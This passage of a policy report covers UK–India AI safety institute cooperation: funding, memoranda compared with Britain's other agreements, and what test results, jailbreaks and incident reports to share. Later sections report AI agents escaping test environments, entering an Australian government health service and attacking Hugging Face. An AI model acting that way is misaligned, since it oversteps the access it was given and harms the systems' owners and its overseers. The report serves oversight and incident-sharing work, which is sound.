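### Narayan's visit in December 2026

Narayan returned to India for five days in December, this time with specific projects. The UK–India AI Adoption Accelerator pairs British companies that have AI products ready to sell with Indian companies willing to try them. A panel had picked four winners in a competition modelled on the TV programme *Dragons' Den*. Three of the pilots are ordinary business uses of AI. Exception, an Edinburgh firm, will try out AI agents for regulated industries with Infosys. Vortex IQ will help HCL find money that companies have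 earned but not collected, and Network Science will connect more than a hundred business systems to several AI models.

The remaining pilot is closer to the institutes' work. Disseqt AI, which sells tools for checking AI systems, will work with the Indian financial technology company CRED on ways to stress-test, monitor and govern AI agents. An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision, such as handling a customer's complaint from start to finish. Stress-testing one means giving it awkward or hostile inputs to see whether it does something it shouldn't, and monitoring means watching for the same failures once it deals with real customers.

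The British institute also tests agents, but it looks for what a model could do in the worst case, whereas CRED presumably wants to know whether its own agents will behave as intended. The results will belong to two private companies, and the Cabinet Office did not promise to publish them. Still, the Indian institute's mandate includes building tools and benchmarks for Indian conditions, and an account of how agents fail at a large Indian financial company would help with that work. Either institute could ask for such an account now, while the companies are still designing the trial.

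The two governments also launched a Youth Hackathon with Eros Innovation, an Indian AI and media company. Teams of British and Indian students will build AI tools for industry and compete for cash prizes, mentoring and internships. As of early December, the Accelerator had winners but no results yet, and applications for the hackathon were due to open in the new year.

Narayan was less definite about security. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan* (2026) summarised his third priority as cybersecurity, although he had called it "AI security" in his interview with ANI. The two overlap, but different British bodies deal with them. Narayan told ANI that the National Cyber Security Centre had sped up its move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption that a future quantum computer could not break), and that this was a shared interest for future work with India. Indian officials who take up his offer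 would therefore need to ask whether he means the cyber centre or the AI institute.

### Who pays

The TSI has no common fund, so each project needs its own source of money. The table lists the main sums the governments and UKRI have announced for joint technology work, and the AI projects for which they gave no figure.

| Project | Announced | Money | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research, AI included | April 2023 | £16 million from Britain, matched by India | UKRI and the Indian government |
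| Future Telecoms research | By July 2025 | £7 million | Joint programme |
| Critical minerals observatory, second phase | July 2025 | £1.8 million | No payer named |
| Connectivity and Innovation Centre (telecoms) | October 2025 | £24 million over four years | Both governments, with BT, Ericsson and Nokia also contributing to the research |
| Joint Centre for AI | October 2025 | No figure | No payer named |
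| Observatory campus in Dhanbad | June 2026 | £1.2 million | India |
| AI Adoption Accelerator | December 2026 | No figure | No payer named |
| Youth Hackathon | December 2026 | No figure | No payer named |

Some of the better-funded projects use AI as a tool for other work. Researchers at the telecoms centre will use it to improve phone networks, according to UKRI's *New initiatives launched during Prime Minister visit to India*, and the minerals observatory has an AI tool for spotting weak points in supply chains. Neither government has announced a sum specifically for testing advanced models together.

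Joint testing would need far less than £24 million. A first project on an open-weight model might take a few researchers on each side, some computing time and a travel budget, and the £1.2 million that India found for a campus in Dhanbad would cover much of that. The institutes could split the cost as the telecoms centre does, with money from both governments and from industry. They would have to be more careful with industry money than the telecoms centre, because an AI developer that paid for tests of its own model would have an interest in the result.

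### Carnegie India's criticism

Chaudhuri and colleagues published the fullest outside assessment of the TSI in May 2025, ten months after the launch. Before publishing it, they held a closed discussion with King's College London for sixty officials, scientists, investors and others, and interviewed people in both capitals. They broadly supported the TSI but could not find a clear strategic reason for it. India's programme with the United States had the personal attention of Modi and President Biden, whereas civil servants seemed to be driving the British one. Chaudhuri and colleagues warned that the TSI might become "yet another science-and-technology bridge" of the kind both countries have with many others. Participants in the discussion wanted stable, long-term funding.

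Two of their six proposals were about export controls, the rules under which a government licenses the transfer of sensitive technology. They wanted senior officials to hold a regular dialogue on these rules, and workshops to explain them. British academics had called working with Indian universities under the current rules "extremely onerous", partly because researchers can't apply for a licence for technology they haven't finished inventing. The institutes could face the same problem if the British authorities decided that some material for testing AI models' cyber or biological abilities needed a licence.

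Three more proposals concerned business and research: Indian versions of Britain's Catapult centres, which help companies turn research into products; fellowships and grants from foundations; and a yearly summit for start-ups. The last proposal was to connect India's national missions, including the IndiaAI Mission, more firmly to the TSI. That proposal matters most for the institutes because the IndiaAI Mission hosts the Indian one. The assessment contains little else about AI and has no section on it, and none of the six proposals is about AI safety.

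The governments did not respond directly to Carnegie India, but their anniversary statement two months later can be read as a reply. In it they cited the telecoms research programme, a link between British and Indian telecoms laboratories, the first phase of the minerals observatory, a partnership on women's health technology and the Bengaluru conference. In October Modi and Starmer welcomed "tangible progress" and personally endorsed the next set of projects, which partly addressed the complaint about political backing. UKRI and India's science department also started an exchange programme for start-ups and incubators, which is fairly similar to one of the proposals.

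The UK-India Technology Security Initiative (TSI) has made decent progress on telecoms and minerals, with named laboratories and published sums. Its AI work is much weaker. After more than two years, it consists of a conference, a centre without a published budget, four company pilots and a hackathon that hasn't started. Carnegie India has asked what the TSI is for, and there is still no clear answer for AI. Security cooperation could be one, and it would suit a programme led by national security advisers better than another round of business pilots.

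### No published agreement between the institutes

Neither institute appears in the main joint documents and announcements of the past two and a half years. These are the TSI factsheet of July 2024, the prime ministers' joint statement of October 2025, both governments' accounts of the foreign ministers' review in June 2026, and the Cabinet Office's announcement of Narayan's visit in December. At least the last three would have been obvious places to mention a signed agreement between the institutes. When Narayan talked to ANI about AI security that week, he spoke of what the two countries could do and cited no existing arrangement.

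This is good evidence that the governments have not announced a formal agreement through their usual diplomatic channels. It doesn't rule out informal cooperation, such as researchers at the two institutes exchanging information by email, or a document that one institute published only on its own website. An official on either side could settle the question with a phone call, and should do so before drafting anything new.

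A new agreement could fit within the TSI without changing the 2024 text. The governments have already said they would explore sharing knowledge about machine learning models, and the deputy security advisers are due to meet every six months. MeitY and the Cabinet Office could put a short proposal from the institutes on the agenda of the next review.

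## Writing an agreement between two institutes

MeitY and the Cabinet Office have to decide what kind of document they want before they can put a proposal to the deputy security advisers. Britain has already signed documents, none of them treaties, that link its institute with counterparts in the United States, Singapore, Australia, Canada and, in November 2026, Norway. Indian officials can learn a good deal from how ministers worded these documents and what happened afterwards.

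### Choosing the instrument

The institutes could start cooperating without a written agreement. A researcher in London can already email one in Chennai about published work without a minister's signature. Informal contact is no longer enough when one of them wants to see unpublished results or needs a pass to the other's building, and an institute can lose the relationship when its researcher changes jobs. Still, informal contact often comes before an agreement. Singapore and Britain already had "active exchanges" on research, standards and testing when they signed their memorandum, according to *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information.

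The usual next step is a memorandum of understanding, like the research one that Britain and India signed in 2023, which is fairly quick to conclude. In Australia, the agency that wants a memorandum drafts it and consults the foreign ministry's treaty lawyers, but does not go through the treaty-making process, according to the ministry, DFAT. Britain and the United States signed theirs on 1 April 2024, five months after announcing their institutes, and it took effect at once, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. It did not need the British Parliament's approval, and the minister, Michelle Donelan, informed Parliament two weeks later in a written statement, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024).

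The vocabulary helps to show whether the signatories meant to bind themselves. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that works on law and human rights, has published a comparison of the language used in treaties and non-binding texts. A memorandum has "participants" who "will" do things, rather than a treaty's "parties" who "shall" do them, and it "comes into operation" rather than "enters into force". British drafters also avoid "agreement" in the title, but titles are an unreliable guide because some states use "MOU" for binding documents too. Officials should therefore state outright that the text creates no legal obligations, as Britain did with the United States in 2025 and with Norway in 2026.

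The governments could instead put a clause about the institutes into a wider technology pact. For India, the obvious pacts to use are the TSI and Vision 2035. Such a clause gets the attention of prime ministers and can use existing review meetings. But it also ties the institutes to the governments' other disputes, as happened with Britain's pact with the United States.

A binding treaty would be the slowest route. According to the UK government's *UK Treaties*, the Foreign Secretary is responsible for concluding a treaty even when another department negotiates it. The government must normally lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. A treaty could impose binding duties to protect secret material, which a memorandum can't. But it would not by itself oblige a private developer to hand over a model, and testing methods change faster than governments ratify treaties.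 A memorandum is enough for joint tests and visits.

### Comparing the British agreements

The table compares the main provisions as the governments have described them. The United States entries come from the UK government's summary of the "key elements", *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The Australian column combines the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) with the UK government's press release, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Canadian columns come from two joint announcements, the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). "Not mentioned" means that a provision does not appear in these accounts, though the signed memorandum may include it.

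| | US, April 2024 | Singapore, November 2024 | Australia, May 2026 | Canada, May 2024 | Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | "intend to" share it "across the breadth of their activities" | "expanding knowledge exchange" | "aim to" share "information and expertise" | "creating pathways for the sharing of expertise" | "will enhance information-sharing arrangements" |
| Joint tests | "intend to" perform "at least one joint testing exercise" on a public model | "joint development of safety testing frameworks" | Best practice for testing; no joint test mentioned | Expertise to support existing tests; no joint test mentioned | "exploring" coordinated evaluations |
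| Staff exchange | "explore personnel exchanges" | Not mentioned | "open the door to staff exchanges" (British account only) | "will put measures in place" for exchanges and secondments | "exploring staff exchanges" |
| Standards | "intend to work with other governments" on them | "collaborating" on standards and protocols | "develop international best practice" | "will also regularly exchange information" on them | "collaborating" on interoperable standards |
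| Research | "collaborate on AI safety technical research" | "enhancing joint efforts" | "conduct joint research" | "intend to collaborate", with the US institute as well | No joint programme mentioned |
| Confidentiality | Sharing subject to national laws "and contracts" | "frameworks" for information sharing and intellectual property | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
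| Money or resources | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | British institute "will share" its priority access to computing | Not mentioned |
| Review date | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Governments that "intend to" run a test break no promise if they never run it. Officials who undertake to "explore" staff exchanges need only hold one meeting. The Canadian text of 2024 has the firmest commitment in the table because the British institute offered something it had, a share of its priority access to the UK's research computers. The American memorandum is the only one with a countable result, a single joint test.

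The reference to contracts in the American memorandum could matter a lot for India. If a developer's contract forbids the British institute from sharing results, a memorandum with MeitY wouldn't release the institute from that obligation. Singapore's provision on intellectual property is also worth copying. If Indian researchers write a benchmark in Tamil and British researchers build the scoring software, somebody will eventually ask who owns the combined work.

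Britain's most recent text, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is the most explicit about how little it requires. Ministers "committed to explore collaboration in the following potential areas", all subject to "available resources". One area is cooperation between the British institute and a Norwegian body, AI Norway, on testing and on the risks of advanced models, with the two countries' cyber security agencies involved.

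The Norwegian statement also suggests that responsibility for Britain's AI agreements is now split between two departments. Narayan signed it and the Cabinet Office published it, but the two governments chose Reynolds's business and science department to coordinate the work. Indian officials could well face the same split. If so, they should ask for a memorandum that covers only the institutes, with the Cabinet Office as the British participant.

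### What became of the American agreement

The American memorandum led to the most practical work. Later in 2024 the two institutes tested models together, including before release, which went further than the testing of a public model that their governments had mentioned. The Digital Insider's *UK and US sign pact to develop AI safety tests* reported that the partnership was modelled on the one between the two countries' signals-intelligence agencies.

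In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its remit. That September Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a broad pact on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, with one clause about the institutes. The White House announced in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership.

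The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, supports "refocuses" better than "strengthens". The governments gave the institutes a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" and wanted them to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, understand the most advanced models better, and exchange staff. "Exchanging talent" is slightly firmer than "explore", the word used in 2024. But the governments left out the joint test, the shared approach to evaluations and the broad sharing of information, and they committed no funds.

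The two governments had written that the deal would take effect alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. In December 2025 the White House suspended it, and Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, asked for "substantial progress" in the trade talks, according to AJ Bell's *US suspends implementation of UK tech cooperation deal*. The disputes were unrelated to AI testing. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) mentioned American frustration over British rules on food and industrial goods. Talks restarted in early 2026, but in October Kirkwood (2026) reported in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the revival was still partial and that the governments were stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules.

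The suspension probably did not affect the 2024 memorandum, since the governments had written that the deal was not meant to change existing agreements. But neither document protected the British institute in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, counted 17 days without access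 and concluded that the institute can no longer assume it will have it.

Judging by the official summary, the White House's request did not break the 2024 memorandum. The summary covers a test on a public model and does not mention early access to unreleased ones. The British institute, AISI, had described the memorandum on its website as an agreement to "share model access", which goes well beyond the summary. Officials in Delhi should read the text of any agreement before the press release about it.

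The episode also limits what Britain can offer India. The American government wanted to see new models before Britain, its closest ally, did, so it might object if British testers discussed them with a third country. A UK–India memorandum would be safer if it began with open-weight models.

### What followed the other signatures

The record of the UK's partnership with Canada is less encouraging than its warm language. In 2024 the two governments agreed to set up secondments, share computing and work towards a full memorandum. When they renewed the partnership almost two and a half years later, they were "exploring" staff exchanges and did not mention shared computing or a memorandum. Some secondments may have gone unannounced, but governments usually advertise their successes in a renewal, and this one didn't list anything the institutes had produced together. The renewal added regular exchanges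 on what new models can do, which would be useful if they take place.

Singapore signed its memorandum with the UK two weeks before the international network of institutes first met. Both countries have since taken part in the network's joint tests, which they could have done without the memorandum, so it is hard to tell what it contributed.

The Australian memorandum is only six months old. Neither government set a deadline for any of the work, so nobody can say whether the institutes are behind schedule. Only summaries of the memorandum are public, although Australia has published the full text of a comparable agreement before, the *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation on artificial intelligence between Australia and Singapore* (Australian Government, 2024). India could reasonably ask that any agreement with the UK be published in full from the start.

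### Signing before the institute is ready

Narayan signed for Britain, and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, signed for Australia. Australia signed while its institute was, in the government's words, "currently being established". Canada did much the same in 2024, when it had announced an institute but not yet the details. India's delay in formally setting up its institute is therefore no reason for Britain to wait.

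Singapore's arrangement may be an even better model for India. Its government designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as the national institute, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, works alongside it. So Britain already has a partner whose institute is based at a university. MeitY could sign on behalf of the IndiaAI Mission and name one or two university cells to do the first year's work.

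Canada's experience suggests that a memorandum signed early can go unused until ministers look for an agreement to renew, if nobody on the other side has the time or authority to pick up the work. India should have at least a technical lead and some computing time in place before it signs, though a building and a statute can come later.

### Whether memoranda make a difference

A sceptic could say that these documents are mostly for show. Ministers sign them on foreign trips and pledge to explore things, but set no budget or date by which anyone could judge them. The US memorandum did not stop the White House's request. The larger Technology Prosperity Deal had presidential backing and a state visit behind it, but was suspended after three months. India and Britain already have plenty of these agreements, and another would be easy for ministers to sign.

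Officials would probably reply that a memorandum is mainly for people inside government. A civil servant who gets a request from a foreign institute first has to find out whether answering is allowed, which can take weeks. A signed memorandum settles that for ordinary material and can also name the person to call. Written permission to send results to a foreign government could matter more to an Indian academic who runs a cell with a ministry's money than to a tester in London.

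The record supports the reply only a little. The American and British institutes did the most together, and they had a memorandum. However, Donelan told Parliament that they were already aligning their methods two weeks after the signing, so they had probably started earlier and might have continued without the memorandum. The official accounts also name no contacts, apart from the two ministries in the Norwegian statement. A memorandum seems to help very little unless people are already keen to work together. The British and Indian governments could make cooperation more likely by writing down a few small tasks with dates.

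### An illustrative UK–India memorandum

The outline below is an illustration. Neither government has proposed it, and lawyers on both sides would change it.

1. **Participants.** The Cabinet Office, for the AI Security Institute, and MeitY, for the IndiaAI Mission. When India formally constitutes its institute, MeitY may transfer its role to it by letter. If either government reorganises its departments, the successor department takes over.
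2. **Status and costs.** The memorandum creates no legal obligations. Each side pays its own staff and travel. MeitY will reserve time on the national GPU pool for the joint work.
3. **First-year work.** Within three months, the participants will publish a plan for testing one open-weight model in English, Hindi and Tamil. Within nine months, they will run the tests and publish the results, including any disagreements. Within twelve, they will publish a first version of a safety benchmark with tasks written by Indian researchers. Each side will host one visiting tester for at least eight weeks.
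4. **Information.** Joint work is public unless the side that supplied the material marks it otherwise. Marked material goes only to people named in advance, who need written consent to pass it on, even to another cell. Contracts with developers take priority.
5. **Contact points.** Each side will name a policy official and a technical lead, who will speak once a month. If one of them leaves, that side will name a replacement within thirty days.
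6. **Review.** The contacts will report to the deputy national security advisers after six months. After a year they will publish a list of the first-year tasks, marking each one as done, late or dropped. The memorandum lapses after two years unless both sides renew it. Either can leave earlier with ninety days' notice.

The outline uses "will" throughout, which British practice treats as non-binding. The governments can therefore promise a test by a certain month without creating a treaty, and missing the date would be embarrassing but not illegal. Writing "explore" instead of making a firm promise is a political choice, not a legal requirement.

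The tasks are deliberately small. The visits are the most likely to be delayed, because little came of the Canadian plans for secondments. The two sides should therefore agree who will travel and arrange their visas before signing.

The first clause includes a successor rule because of what happened to DSIT. The notice period is half the 180 days that Britain and the United States set as a fallback in 2025, because two small teams have less to wind up. MeitY should find out early whether it needs clearance from India's foreign ministry or cabinet, since that could take longer than agreeing the text.

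## Deciding what information to share

Even with a signed memorandum, the British institute would have to decide whether to share each test result, method or warning with India. Lara Thurnherr (2025) sets out a way to make such decisions in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. She wrote for the British and American institutes, which had to decide what to share with the other members of the international network. India is outside the network, but British officials would face much the same choices with an Indian partner.

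### Thurnherr's two questions

Thurnherr asks two questions about an item that seems worth sharing: whether it contains sensitive company information, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or harm national security if it leaked. Officials answer each question yes, no or unclear. If both answers are no, they share the item by default. If either is yes, they keep it from the network for now, although they may give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they decide case by case, according to their country's priorities.

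She applied the questions to 14 kinds of information. The names in quotation marks are hers.

| Tier | Items | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default ("No Brainers") | Lessons from running an institute, and its research plans; evaluation standards; risk management standards; software for running evaluations; definitions of an AI incident | Little risk, and other institutes can work faster or agree more easily |
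| Decide case by case ("Gray Area") | Preliminary research; detailed evaluation methods; risk estimates and forecasts of capabilities; results of tests on released models; results of pre-release tests, shared after release | Much depends on the level of detail; some of it could help misuse or annoy a developer |
| Keep back, or share only with trusted partners ("High Trust") | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; results of pre-release tests, shared before release; access to unreleased models; company secrets such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data sets and algorithms | A leak could help thieves or rival states, and could cost the institute its access |

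Results of pre-release tests appear in two tiers because they become less sensitive once the model is released. An official who has to refuse an Indian request for them before the release may be able to grant it afterwards.

Thurnherr gave three reasons for a country with leading AI companies to share information. Institutes that see each other's standards and evidence are more likely to agree on testing, which spares companies conflicting demands and gives them less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Sharing also builds trust, since other governments can see that the better-informed country takes its responsibility seriously. Finally, it builds capacity, because institutes with early access to British research and tools don't have to repeat the work.

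The main risks are that companies lose confidence in the institute and that the material leaks. A company that thinks its secrets have been shared too widely may stop supplying them. A leak can do damage even if nobody steals a model, because testers often need special techniques to bring out a dangerous ability, and those techniques would also help someone who wanted to misuse it. Test results might also show a competitor which lines of research are promising. Thurnherr also pointed out that research which makes a system safer tends to make it more reliable, so her second question often has no clear answer.

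She mentioned three further problems but left them out of the framework. Sharing takes staff time. An institute that has told its partners about a strategy may find it harder to change course. Too much sharing could also produce a research "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same methods and makes the same mistakes. Leaving out this last problem matters for India because the British institute's testing software passes both questions easily but is among the items most likely to make Indian testers work exactly as British ones do. Indian researchers could guard against that by writing and running their own tasks before they look at the British ones.

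Thurnherr's answers assume sharing with a whole group, and the chance of a leak rises with the number of recipients. A single partner should therefore be able to receive more than the whole network, and she suggested that institutes could share some High Trust items bilaterally. Britain's renewed partnership with Canada is a closer arrangement of this kind. But India may not be a single recipient in practice, because a British finding sent to every cell of the Indian institute could spread about as widely as one sent to the whole network.

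### The developers' veto

Developers give the British institute access voluntarily, so they have a near-veto over what it can tell India. A developer can write limits into the access agreement or object when the institute asks to share something abroad. The institute then has to weigh the value of one exchange with India against its chance of testing the developer's next model, and it will usually defer to the developer.

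*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 companies and gave all of them zero for commitment to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. The companies did better on disclosing results themselves. Anthropic scored 77 per cent, partly for committing to share evaluation summaries with government bodies and others. Google DeepMind scored 43 per cent and said only that it was "aiming" to inform the appropriate authorities in certain severe cases.

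By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said publicly that outside evaluators should have editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the secrets a lab most wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

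Those talks were about evaluators embedded in the companies. Developers would probably worry more about a foreign ministry or university, because they would have no contract with it and little chance of compensation if it leaked their secrets.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a clause for private evaluators that would let a developer block publication of the findings but still require disclosure of the assessment's purpose and dates. With a similar clause, the British institute could tell India that it had tested a company's model for cyber abilities in a certain month, without saying what it found. Indian officials would then know what to ask for once the model came out.

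Consent is easiest to get before testing starts, when both sides are still negotiating. The institute could ask developers to agree in the access contract to let it send specified kinds of results to a named foreign institute, perhaps thirty days after release. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) urged Canada and the European Union to jointly demand visibility of unreleased models. Britain and India could make a more modest joint request, for permission to exchange results that one of them already holds. India is a big enough market that developers would probably at least consider it.

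### What British law allows and requires

The institute has little legal power over a developer that is reluctant to cooperate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), published in April, notes that the institute cannot compel a company to disclose information or change a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI risks. These include the lack of legal powers for access to models and of mandatory incident reporting, so a developer doesn't have to tell the institute when something goes wrong.

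The institute can generally share methods it has invented and results it has obtained from public versions of a model, unless they are dangerous enough to be classified as secret. It has less freedom with material that companies supply, because it has to respect their contracts and the ordinary law on confidential information.

The government announced new measures on 12 October in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). According to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), they included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. At about the same time, ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect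 AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause still had to pass into law, and a month later the MPs listed the missing power as a gap.

Thurnherr expected her results to change if an institute had the power to demand information, since it would have less need to stay on good terms with companies. That power would weaken developers' veto over what the institute can see, but perhaps not over what it can share. When Parliament lets a public body demand confidential information, it often restricts who else may see it. Indian officials should check whether the final text allows disclosure to a foreign institute. If it doesn't, the British institute could learn much more about new models but be unable to share it with them.

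### The Canadian argument for openness

Thurnherr wants officials to check an item before they release it. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026, instead says that evaluators should "maximize transparency" by default and withhold particular details only when they have a reason. It is one of a series of posts by network members, alongside the network's joint guidance for evaluators.

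The Canadian institute wants evaluators to report at least the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. A score alone can mislead. If a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, its score on other, similar questions could plausibly be between 74 and 89 per cent. Another model that scores 87 on the same test may not be better, because the two ranges overlap.

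The institute would withhold three kinds of material:

- sets of questions and answers with dangerous content, such as how to make a weapon
- techniques for getting round a model's safeguards
- test questions that developers might use, deliberately or by accident, to train later models.

If the British and Indian institutes built a joint benchmark, they would have to keep a large share of the tasks unpublished, because a model that has seen the questions in training can score well without having the skill being tested. They would also need to agree who holds the unpublished tasks.

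How much detail to share also depends on the audience. The public would get enough to understand a result, while developers would get the full details of a weakness so that they could fix it. "Trusted actors" such as governments would fall between the two, and could receive sensitive material under suitable controls. For a jailbreak, the Canadian institute suggests secure transmission to bodies with "an established role" in improving safety, such as the network's members. India was not on the list of members that the AI Security Institute published on 23 July. The Indian government has also yet to formally constitute its institute, which would therefore have some difficulty showing an established role.

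The two approaches lead to similar results for most items but differ over unclear ones. Under Thurnherr's framework, an official who isn't sure can decide not to share, while a Canadian official would first need to explain what harm the disclosure might do. The Canadian presumption is probably better for ordinary joint work between London and Delhi, because busy officials often won't share something unless they have to. But the Canadian list of things to withhold does not include trade secrets, so the British institute would still need to ask Thurnherr's first question about those.

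### Five cases between London and Delhi

All of these cases are hypothetical, although two of them involve tools and events that exist.

Testing software is the easiest to share. The British institute's program, Inspect, contains no company secrets and is not dangerous by itself. Thurnherr used it as an example of evaluation infrastructure, which she would share by default. An Indian team can already download Inspect, so Britain would be offering staff time, for instance to help with problems that arise in Indian scripts. A set of cyber tasks that runs on Inspect needs a separate decision, because the tasks themselves could be dangerous.

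Suppose next that testers find a popular chatbot refuses dangerous requests less often in Hindi than in English. If they used the public version, they have no confidential information to protect. If the developer gave them special access, perhaps with some safeguards switched off, they have to check the contract. A criminal would learn little from the overall score except to try Hindi, which is easy to find out anyway. The prompts that got through would be much more useful. Thurnherr put results on released models in the grey area and thought the level of detail mattered. The institutes could exchange scores straight away, with margins of error, since a gap of four refusals in a hundred might be due to chance. They could send the prompts to the developer and a few named testers, and publish a general account after the developer has had time to fix the fault. If the model is open-weight, people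 will keep using copies that the developer can't repair, so the institutes may never be able to publish the prompts.

A method for drawing out a model's cyber abilities is harder to judge. Suppose the British institute has found a way to set up a model so that it completes far more hacking tasks. Because the institute invented the method, it involves no company's secrets unless it drew on a developer's confidential advice. The answer to the second question is unclear at best, because an Indian tester needs the method to avoid underestimating a model, but an attacker could use it to get the same improvement. The method might also work on open-weight models, which anyone can run.

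Thurnherr would decide case by case what to share. The British institute could tell India how much the method raised the scores and how much computing it took, without explaining how it worked. Indian testers would then know that their own results were probably too low, and roughly by how much. If they needed the method itself, the British team could let two or three named people use it on a computer under British control. This would be slower than emailing a file, but nobody could spread the method widely by carelessly forwarding it.

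Results on an unreleased model clearly contain company information, and a leak could well harm security too. The British institute should not send them without the developer's written consent, even if it trusts the Indian recipients completely. After the September dispute over British access to new American models, it would probably also consider the reaction in Washington. Once the model is released, the results move to the grey area. Before then, the institute might consider a warning that does not name the company, such as a forecast that models will soon be able to break into a certain type of system. That could work if several companies' models had the ability, but if only one did, people in the industry would quickly guess which.

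In the last case, an AI agent escapes its test environment, a closed computer system meant to contain it, and reaches the internet. A full report by the company would describe weaknesses in its defences. Thurnherr put reports of cyber incidents at AI companies in the highest tier for that reason, although she thought institutes might share less detailed versions. Indian defenders would urgently need to know which systems the agent had reached, when, and what traces to look for, so the British institute could share that part of the report. It could withhold the explanation of how the agent escaped, which they would not need, at least until the company had fixed the weakness.

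### Warning another government about an incident

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and got into government systems. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found no evidence that individual patients' records were accessed. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in September, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected, concerning or unauthorised behaviour by its models. OpenAI said it would publish such reports regularly.

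Regular publication is useful for research, but a government whose computers are under attack needs to know the same day. Because Britain doesn't require companies to report incidents, the British institute may hear too late to warn anyone. An agreement with India could not solve this problem, because it could only ensure that once one government knows about an incident, the other soon does too.

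The United States and China have agreed on a channel for such warnings, even though they trust each other much less than Britain and India do. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, decided in May 2026 to start official talks on AI. The previous round was in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal excluded export controls on chips. Leaving out the most bitter dispute probably made the proposal easier to accept.

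Less than a week later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details.

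In November Bessent said that the US and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Thurnherr would share evaluation standards by default, and the American plan suggests that even rivals may consider them safe to discuss.

The channel is still vague. EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument, from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical fault for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two governments might begin with technical information that revealed nothing sensitive. After Trump and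 Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions but no further details of the channel.

Britain and India could settle these details before they announce anything. Thurnherr put definitions of an AI incident in the tier to share by default, so the institutes could start on one without waiting for a minister. A first version might cover:

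- an AI agent that gets into a system its operators did not mean it to enter
- the theft of an advanced model
- a failure of safeguards that gives ordinary users serious help with a weapon or a cyber attack.

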